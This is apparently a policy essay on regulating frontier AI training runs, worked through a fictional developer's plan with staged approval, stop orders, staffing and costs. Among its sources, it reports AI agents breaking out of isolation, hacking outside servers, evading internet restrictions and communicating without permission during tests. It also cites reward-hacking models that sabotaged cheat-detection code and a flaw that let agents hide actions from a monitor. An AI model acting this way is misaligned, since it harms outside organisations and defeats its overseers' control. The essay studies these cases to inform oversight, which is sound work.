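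Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition, then tested them on longer sums than those in training. Models of the same size had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters, among other things. At some sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but a developer who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump in ability.

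The researchers found a similar split in a small language model after replacing some of its final parameters with random ones and retraining it 80 times. Some copies learned the format of a multiple-choice exam and others never did, even when scored on a continuous scale. A model three times as large learned it every time. These experiments were far below frontier scale, but they suggest that chance matters less once a model is comfortably large enough for a skill. But a new frontier model may be only just large enough for the abilities that officials are asking about. Two companies could then follow the same approved plan and get different results, and neither could afford to repeat the run. Officials should therefore ask Halden for the probability that its model will pass a danger threshold, as well as its expected score.

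### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Studies since 2025 have tested forecasts of skill more systematically, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve on only 18 (39%). On the others, it fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in method, such as measuring loss on computer code instead of web text, could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

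*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had more success by predicting an upper limit instead of an exact score. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute would not exceed. They fitted the limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, the limit kept rising as training methods improved.

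An upper limit is close to what a regulator needs, because it allows for clever post-training. But the test covered only amounts of compute that both the older and the newer models had used, and a frontier run usually goes beyond that range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark it studied, forecasts were useful when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable when only smaller models were available. By that standard, Halden's pre-training would need a test model of at least 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $1.35 million. A regulator could reasonably refuse to rely on a forecast made without a test model of that size.

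Newer methods have reduced the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a program on the records of open models and predicted scores on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99%, which is 44% lower than the error from the usual curves. But the error on the one task that matters can still be large. A developer with a new architecture may also be unable to use most forecasting methods, which need either models of several sizes or useful scores from many existing models, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

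Reinforcement learning makes forecasting harder. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam scores came mainly from pre-training and that later training on human feedback hardly changed them, so anyone who could predict the results of pre-training could largely predict the finished model. Caputo warned in 2025 that regulators had been relying on this predictability and would lose some of it as developers turned to reasoning models.

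Research since then has restored some of that predictability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments to fit curves for reinforcement learning, and successfully predicted the course of a run of 100,000 chip-hours. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to the mathematics performance of models with up to 32 billion parameters and extrapolated them to a model with 72 billion. Neither result covers a run as large as Halden's, whose reinforcement learning would take roughly 56 million of the same chip-hours, more than 500 times as many as the 100,000 chip-hour run. The first paper also found that different training recipes level off at different scores, so a forecast for one recipe may not hold for another.

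Officials could also extrapolate from the scores of successive models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of doing this on 38 past models. They predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and warned that this might be too low. The prediction was slightly too high, as Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

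Forecasts of models' hacking ability have been too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether the two models began a faster trend or were exceptions. Its tests can no longer measure such models well, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solve nearly all of those.

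Panels of forecasters have also expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people had made in 2022, on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The typical expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical skilled forecaster in 2035. An AI system reached it in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested experts were still substantially underestimating progress.

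Halden forecasts that its model will complete 6 to 10 of 20 hacking exercises. An official who knew this history would ask whether the run's precautions would still be adequate if the model completed 15. Requiring developers to file forecasts could also improve the evidence over time. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal. If every developer had to do this, officials could compare each company's forecasts with its results after a few runs and allow a wider margin for companies whose forecasts were usually too low.

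### How the model will tend to behave

Nobody has a scaling law for predicting how honest or restrained a model will be. Some undesirable traits appear only when reinforcement learning begins to reward them, so tests on the base model may not reveal them. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example. OpenAI reportedly hoped to reuse its base model, which suggests that the company blamed the later training for the model's dishonesty or thought more training could remove it.

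In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, and in 12% of tests it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

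The researchers had taught the model the tricks on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it suggests that a sentence in the training instructions can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Before the experiment, an official reading the plan would have had little reason to think the sentence mattered.

Behaviour also varies from one attempt to the next. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking skill. It had run the same challenge 122 times across several models, and it found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. If every run had the same 8% chance of this, an inspector who ran the test ten times would have a 43% chance of seeing no such action.

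Before a large run, Halden's best evidence would come from briefly training an existing smaller model on the tasks and rewards Halden plans to use, and checking for cheating and other unwanted behavior over hundreds of attempts. A bad result would be a strong reason to change the plan, but a good result would be weaker evidence that the plan is safe, because a more capable model might find tricks that the smaller one missed.

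### What the plan shows about the set-up

AISI's incident would have been easier to prevent by looking at the set-up than by predicting the models' behaviour. The agents could reach the live internet during an exercise in attacking computers, and an official could have objected to that without knowing how capable they were or how often they would misbehave.

Officials can also test some rewards without a model. If Halden plans to reward its model for repairing programs, an official can delete the tests from a broken program, submit it to the scoring software and see whether it earns full marks. This finds only the tricks someone thinks to try, but each trick that works reveals a fault Halden can fix before training.

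Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning can stop an action if the reasoning reveals a harmful intention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because AI systems are otherwise hard to interpret.

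The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading developers, warns in *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers could easily lose this advantage through their choices. It advises them, other things being equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice", and to publish tests of how well it reflects what the model is doing. A plan can show whether the model will reason in ordinary text, whether any reward depends on how the reasoning looks, and when Halden will test it, but not whether the reasoning will still reflect what the model is doing after months of reinforcement learning.

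Officials judging the set-up still need some idea of how strong the model could become, because a sealed-off computer that can contain a weak model may not contain a strong one. But if they are unsure, they can ask for more isolation, which Halden can provide even though nobody can forecast the model's ability with certainty. Some faults, such as a checkpoint store open to hundreds of contractors, are unacceptable whatever the forecast.

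### Approving a run in stages

Supporters of prior review can reply that officials needn't judge everything at the start. A regulator could approve only the next stage of a run and use the results to decide on the one after it. Avin's blueprint proposes this approach, and the nuclear commission follows it when it leaves named questions open in a construction permit. For Halden, the stages might look like this.

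| Decision | Evidence on ability | Evidence on behaviour | What to check in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pre-training | Forecasts from smaller models | Habits of earlier models | Protection of checkpoints against theft |
| Start reinforcement learning | The base model after a short trial of further training | Early signs from the same trial | Rewards, tools, network access and monitoring |
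| Continue reinforcement learning | Tests of a checkpoint | Many repeated tests of the checkpoint | Alerts and escape attempts so far |
| Allow internal use | Tests of the working model | Tests in realistic conditions | Access to the company's code and systems |

There is good evidence that forecasts improve during training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's loss at the end of pre-training strongly predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* used the first steps of a run to predict the rest. An official deciding whether reinforcement learning should begin would therefore know considerably more than one who had seen only the original plan.

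How early officials look still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that scores in reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve, and that researchers can't reliably identify its ceiling until the run is long enough to approach it. A simplified curve shows the problem. Let the number of hacking exercises that Halden's model completes be

S = A / (1 + M/C)

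where A is the ceiling, C is the share of the planned reinforcement learning completed so far, and M is the share at which the model reaches half its ceiling. Compare a model with a ceiling of 8 exercises and M of 10% with another that has a ceiling of 16 and M of 21%. After 5% of the training, both complete about 3 exercises. After 20%, they complete about 5 and 8, a difference that could still be luck with only 20 exercises. By the end, they complete about 7 and 13. The 7 is within Halden's forecast, while the 13 is above the limit at which it promised to stop.

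A further check halfway through and a longer set of exercises would both help, but a model may still gain an ability between checks. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer one completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Approval of a checkpoint should therefore cover only a limited amount of further training.

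Staged tests are weakest at assessing behaviour, because inspectors may not repeat a test often enough to see a rare action, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how audits and monitoring could become less reliable as models grow more capable. A regulator that allows a run to continue after tests find no problems should still require the isolation and monitoring it would have required had the tests not been done.

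A checkpoint test, like a stop order, cannot undo a theft or an attack that has already happened. Officials can put off much of the work of judging what a model can do until there is a model to test. But before pre-training starts, they have to decide who can access the checkpoints, and before the model gets any tools, they have to decide what it can access.

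## A review from filing to decision

A staged review needs deadlines, a rule for what happens when officials miss them, and a way to challenge a decision. The plan of Halden, a fictional company, can show how these fit together under a fictional law. Halden must wait 30 days before pre-training, and a small federal office may object in that time. Halden then needs the office's permission to start reinforcement learning.

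| Step | Who has to show what | If officials miss the deadline | What Halden may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check (5 days) | Halden: every required item is there | The filing counts as complete | Prepare |
| Standstill before pre-training (30 days) | The office: a fault on a listed ground | Pre-training may start | Prepare |
| Delay (up to 30 days) | Halden: it has repaired the fault | Pre-training may start 5 days after Halden reports the repair | Repair the fault |
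| Licence for reinforcement learning (30 days) | Halden: its safety case is sound | Reinforcement learning may not start | Finish pre-training |
| Change of plan (10 days) | Halden: the safety case still holds | The change may not go ahead | Continue on the old plan |
| Stop order (14 days, renewable) | The office: a broken condition or a serious danger | The order lapses | Test and secure the model |
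| Appeal (10 days) | The office: its ground was sound | The order lapses | The same, with the run still stopped |

### Filing the plan

Halden's engineers meet the office on 1 February, a month before they file. They learn which items need the most detail, and the office books outside testers for May. Under this law, the office's advice isn't binding, but the office must explain in writing if it later departs from it. If officials had to promise that a plan following their advice would pass, Halden could rely on the advice, but officials would say very little before seeing a full plan.

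Private advice also shouldn't turn into a rule for everyone. American agencies normally have to consult the public before they change binding requirements, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law. Consultation slows an agency down, but it makes it harder for the best-informed company to shape the rules in meetings. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator and the developer agree on the release tests during training. That makes sense for release, since both sides will know more by then, but Halden needs to know what would halt its run before the run begins.

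Halden files on 1 March. On 5 March the office returns the plan because Halden promised "no internet" without listing the services that the model can reach. Halden supplies the list on 8 March, and the 30 days start then. If the 30 days started at filing, a developer could file an almost empty form and let the time run out. But when they start only after the filing is complete, officials could delay the start by repeatedly finding gaps. The law therefore lets the office return a filing only once, with a full list of what is missing.

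### Questions and the first decision

On 18 March officials ask who can open the store of checkpoints. Halden answers on 22 March, and its list includes several hundred contractors. By 25 March a reviewer has also noticed that Halden won't test for hacking ability until the run is over.

The law has to specify whether a question stops the clock. If every question stopped it, officials who were behind could gain time by asking another, but if none did, Halden could answer slowly until the standstill ended. Here Halden gets three days for each answer, and the clock stops only while an answer is late. Halden took four days to answer a question, so the deadline moves from 7 April to 8 April.

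The office can now clear the run, clear it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. The missing test doesn't need to delay the run, so officials make it a condition that outsiders test a checkpoint halfway through pre-training. They do delay the run over the exposed network, because nobody can undo a theft. The office has to prove the fault, which is easy with Halden's own list of contractors, and Halden then has to show that it has fixed the problem.

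A delay without a time limit could become a refusal that nobody has to justify. If the office could not renew a delay, Halden could wait it out and change nothing. The law allows renewal only on a new ground or on evidence that the old fault remains. Dario Amodei's November outline for legislation would need a similar rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, says that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors, and that a qualified agency could extend it. Unless the law said what justifies an extension, the agency could keep extending the wait.

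Refusal should be harder, requiring the office to show that no available condition could make the run acceptably safe. This might be the case if Halden expected a model far too capable for its isolation measures to contain. Because such a case would rest on a forecast, the law requires the head of the office to sign the refusal and lets Halden file a new plan at any time. Amodei appears to accept a power of this kind. According to Diario TI, which gives a fuller account than Common Dreams, regulators could block training runs as well as releases and internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

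Halden reports on 4 April that it has locked the contractors out. Inspectors confirm this on 7 April, and pre-training begins the next day, 24 days later than Halden wanted. Halden could have avoided most or all of that wait by filing sooner. If it had filed a complete plan on 13 February, the standstill would have ended on 15 March, its intended start date, and officials would probably have found both faults in time for Halden to fix them.

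### Checkpoints, a change of plan and a stop order

Pre-training reaches its halfway point on 6 May. Outside testers take a checkpoint, fine-tune it briefly and test it for a week while the run continues. Pausing the run for that week would leave $16.8 million worth of chip time unused. Because the run continues, an eighth of the pre-training takes place before anyone knows the result. The office accepts this because the model has no tools yet and the checkpoints are now secure.

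Halden files its safety case for reinforcement learning on 4 May, so the office's 30 days end on 3 June, the same day as pre-training. The review therefore doesn't delay Halden, but officials have to form most of their view from an unfinished model and check a later checkpoint in the last few days. They grant the licence on 3 June. As Halden proposed, one condition is that training stops if the model completes more than 12 of the 20 hacking exercises.

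On 15 June Halden asks to let the model search the live web. The change needs approval because it would undermine Halden's claim that the model can't reach anything outside the cluster. Training continues on the old plan while officials decide, because developers would ask for changes as rarely as they could if asking halted the run. On 24 June the office refuses live access but allows stored copies of web pages.

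Two days later, just over halfway through reinforcement learning, the model completes 13 exercises. Halden's head of research suspects that the solution to one of them leaked into the training data, and wants to carry on. An outside evaluator who works at the company tells the office, which issues a stop order on 27 June. The office only has to show that the model completed more than 12 exercises, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to show under the FRONTIER Act that a catastrophe is imminent.

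The order stops this model's training and its use with tools, but allows safety tests and doesn't affect Halden's other work. A developer needs fairly precise controls to obey an order like that. The Insider reports that OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut off a model within 35 seconds, gives every research job its own identifier, and that the company keeps checking for models running outside the system. Officials could name one job in an order and later inspect the log to see whether it had stayed off.

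They would also have to define what counts as a safety test. Anthropic has a voluntary rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Under a stop order, the regulator should decide, because tests of a dangerous skill can also help a developer improve that skill.

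Halden appeals on 29 June to a panel of one judge and two technical experts. The run stays stopped during the appeal, because the remaining 23 days of training could otherwise finish before a ruling. Delay therefore favors the office, so the panel has ten days to rule. If the panel misses that deadline, the order lapses, so the public bears the risk of a late ruling. The law could instead keep the order in force until the panel rules, but Halden might then lose months to a crowded calendar even if it was right.

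The panel finds that one exercise had leaked, but the model completes 12 to 14 of the other 19 in each of five repeated tests. The panel therefore upholds the order on 9 July, and the office renews it based on the new evidence. Halden tests its isolation against the stronger model, removes some tools and files a revised safety case. Training resumes from the saved checkpoint on 20 July and ends on 12 August, 47 days later than Halden first planned.

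### What a delay costs

If Halden's 50,000 chips had stood idle for all 47 days, the delay would have cost about $113 million, nearly half of the about $247 million spent on all the computing in the run.

The largest developers would lose more. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, idle machines on that scale would cost

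100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day,

or $144 million over 30 days. The price matters a lot. At $1.50 the 30 days would cost $108 million, and at $4, which may be nearer the price of newer chips, $288 million.

Few of the machines would stand idle, because a large developer can use them to run experiments, generate data, train smaller models or serve customers. If that work were worth three-quarters as much as the delayed run, the loss at $2 would fall to $36 million. A developer that knows about a wait in advance can line up such work, so a standstill period should waste less than a sudden stop order of the same length. Some safety work also uses the same chips. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, according to experts, OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is about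 the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for one to three days.

Lost lead time adds to the cost of a delay. Suppose Halden's new model would earn an extra $10 million a day for as long as it was ahead of its rivals. A 30-day delay for Halden alone could then cost it up to $300 million, about twice the rent on 100,000 idle machines. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, as saying that voluntarily slowing down "worsens your positioning in the race". A developer loses less of its lead in a standstill that applies to every developer than in a voluntary pause, because its rivals have to wait too. A stop order applies to only one company, so that company bears the full loss.

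Investors' reactions don't help much in estimating that loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that a widely used share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, so investors already knew about it.

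### The pauses of 2026

The voluntary pauses of 2026 are better evidence of what a delay is like. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to stop. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | When it ended |
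|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | Customer products, most research and smaller runs | New safety and security requirements for training | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for software developers | Repairs to its isolation, better monitoring and no internet access | 1 October, after 11 days |
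| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | Product releases | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic had also restricted some training in the summer, after its models broke out of test environments. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

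None of these companies' pauses stopped everything at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first cut off research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume, giving safety and alignment work priority for the new, more secure environments. A regulator that lifted a stop order would probably also have to review jobs one by one, which takes more staff than issuing the order.

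A law that let the regulator stop training for 14 days might also disrupt a developer's work for considerably longer. In mid-August, when OpenAI's two-week pause was over, its head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

OpenAI's first set of repairs was not enough. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, another model in training got out through DNS. 北京商报 reports that this time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, that human reviewers received it three minutes later, and that OpenAI will not restart that model's run. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents OpenAI set to attack its own training systems during the pause found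 weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside.

A regulator might have missed the same weaknesses in August, but it could have asked for an attack of this kind before the large run restarted, as inspectors did before Halden resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents had escaped their isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Eleven days were enough to find and close these routes, so a useful safety delay can be fairly short if the developer puts enough people and computing into it.

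Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

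Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, nobody outside will see training begin, and Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough. The blog still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. A duty to file would solve part of this problem with little effort. Officials would have the planned date in writing before any delay, and could then check the reasons for the delay and the repairs.

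The pauses did little visible harm to either company's products. OpenAI released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), though it shelved the version in between. Anthropic released several models in the autumn. Harm may still appear later, since a delay to pre-training affects a model that customers would not have seen for months. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

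### Whether a regulator could staff this

Khan puts the number of frontier developers at about five. Suppose each starts two pre-training runs and six large reinforcement-learning runs a year. If a pre-training review takes six people four weeks and a reinforcement-learning review takes eight people four weeks, the office needs

5 × (2 × 24 + 6 × 32) = 1,200 person-weeks,

or about 27 reviewers who each work 44 weeks a year. With as many again for inspections, legal work, security and management, it would have about 55 staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $22 million a year, less than the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for five days. These are only rough assumptions. If developers started ten reinforcement-learning runs a year, which OpenAI's recent releases suggest is possible, the office would need about 42 reviewers instead of 27.

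Britain could probably afford such a team already. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, which is about the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for two days. Both institutes mainly test models and advise on them, and neither has had to decide within 30 days whether a company may train a model.

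Finding reviewers who understand training software, computer security and AI evaluation would probably be harder than paying for them. Khan notes that the government has secure computers and classified knowledge of weapons, but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. Officials would also need security clearances and agreements between agencies before they could use much of that knowledge. An office staffed for an average month could fall behind if three developers filed at once. Advance notice of dates would help, as Belfield suggests, but rivals often work to similar schedules.

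What happens then depends on whether the developer may proceed without a decision. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model if the evaluation was late, and CAISI couldn't block a release in any case. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The same would be true of Halden's wait before pre-training. Under the licence for reinforcement learning, a late decision would hold up Halden's run, so Halden would have a good reason to lobby for a bigger budget for its regulator.

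Outside evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the missing staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked frontier developers to accept them, and in his second essay he proposed making them compulsory. Diario TI compares the arrangement with bank supervision. American bank examiners work full time at the largest banks, so they can see how a bank makes its decisions as well as what it reports. An evaluator at Halden could have read the scoring code, watched the tests, and told the office about the 13 exercises the same day.

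Some evidence suggests that this works. Besides METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models by examining internal data and interviewing staff. Outsiders could hardly have produced either result from published documents.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have given less access than they promised because it would expose their intellectual property and is expensive and annoying to provide. He also doubts that risk reports mean much unless someone has the authority to reject a bad one. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions. An evaluator inside the company could notice a difference like this, but would need someone to report it to.

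The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. If Halden chooses and pays its evaluators, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. The regulator could pay evaluators from a fee charged to every developer, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing one company.

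Evaluators who spend years at one developer may still come to see things its way, so the regulator should rotate them. It should also keep the decisions to clear, delay or stop a run for its own officials, who have to give reasons and whose decisions can be overturned on appeal. Evaluators' contracts should let them report directly to the regulator without the developer's consent. Without that right, the evaluator at Halden would have needed the head of research's permission to report the 13 exercises.

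## The argument for acting at training rather than at deployment

A regulator that waited until Halden had finished its model could test the model instead of judging a plan. Supporters of review before training have to explain why the state should give up that advantage. Their argument has five steps.

1. A model can do harm before its release, through theft, through use inside the company, or through its own actions in training and testing.
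2. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
3. Once a developer has paid for a model and the model exists, the pressure to use it grows.
4. Controls on release and internal use would come too late or be too weak.
5. Some public power must therefore apply before or during training.

The last step covers two different policies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Under a power that applies before training, a run can't start until officials have looked at the plan. A power that applies during training could consist only of inspections, reports and stop orders for runs that began without permission.

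### Harm before release

Carmakers and drug companies test their products before sale because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach doesn't suit powerful AI, which can endanger the public as soon as a company has it. A thief could copy the weights, or employees could secretly use the model for their own ends. An AI agent could also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, even while the developer was still training it. METR considers tests before release necessary, but too late to address these dangers.

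Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), published three months later, focuses on companies' internal use of their own AI systems. It expects the companies that build the most advanced systems to be the first to use them, and calls the governance of this internal use a "critical blind spot".

Both papers were largely predictions. The incidents of 2026 gave them some support, though the companies have not reported stolen weights in any of the cases below.

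OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with reduced safeguards when agents broke out and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour had developed earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them during a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. The training rewarded some of this cheating. Agents also increasingly communicated with each other without permission during the run.

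The evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research wrote an independent 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. OpenAI's account is still fairly believable on this point because it reflects badly on the company's own methods.

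A review before training might have caught part of the problem. CyberScoop's report on the same findings (2026) says that OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. An official who read that in a filing could have asked what the agents would do when a task was impossible, and whether anyone would monitor them during tests. Both questions would have exposed faults. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The company's monitors weren't running on the test.

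OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. An official would also have had little chance of finding the software flaws that let the agents out, because OpenAI had itself tested the isolation and missed them.

Oversight during training would have had more opportunities to intervene. A team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the breach. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. With a duty to report such events, an outsider would have learned of the May event in time to act, provided the team recognised it as reportable. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July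 didn't know how significant it was.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before deployment. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes Anthropic's cases to misconfigured evaluations. A review before training would probably have missed such a mistake, because a developer may not set up a test until months after it files its plan. Someone inspecting the test environment on the day of the test could have found it.

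During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The harm was slight, but the incident suggests that paperwork offers limited protection, because OpenAI already had a safety case for the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The scoring already penalised what the agent did, so an official who checked the rewards would have found nothing to correct. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

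An official who only read the safety case would probably have approved that run, but requiring OpenAI to attack the run's isolation and rehearse stopping it might have revealed both faults before training began.

During limited internal use of its model for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its existing tests of the finished model had missed. A review before training would have been even less likely to predict them.

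A sceptic could accept all these facts but argue that they show careless testing rather than dangerous training. OpenAI had removed protections that it keeps on the models its customers use. When it later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this view, the companies should make their testing safer, but the facts have no bearing on whether they should need permission to train.

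But training involves so many attempts that a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, Halden's reinforcement learning covers

(5 × 10²⁵) / (8 × 5 × 10¹¹) = 1.25 × 10¹³ tokens.

If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens on average, the model makes 125 million attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 would include an attack on an outside system. If that rate fell a hundredfold, 125 attempts would still include an attack, and Halden would depend on its isolation to stop them all. Developers also can't keep all the safeguards on during tests, because they need to know what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed them.

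However, the sceptic is right that each of these cases supports better isolation and monitoring at least as strongly as it supports requiring permission to train.

### Harm that nobody can undo

METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than use. A company can end the danger from customers by taking a model off the market, and the danger from staff by forbidding them to use it. But stopping a training run doesn't remove the danger of theft, because the company still has the weights.

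A simple calculation shows how this danger accumulates. Suppose that thieves have a 1% chance of copying Halden's weights in any week. The chance that they succeed at least once in n weeks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to about 8% over the eight weeks of pre-training and 41% over a year. If Halden stopped the run after four weeks but kept its checkpoints, the risk would go on growing, although the thieves would get a weaker model.

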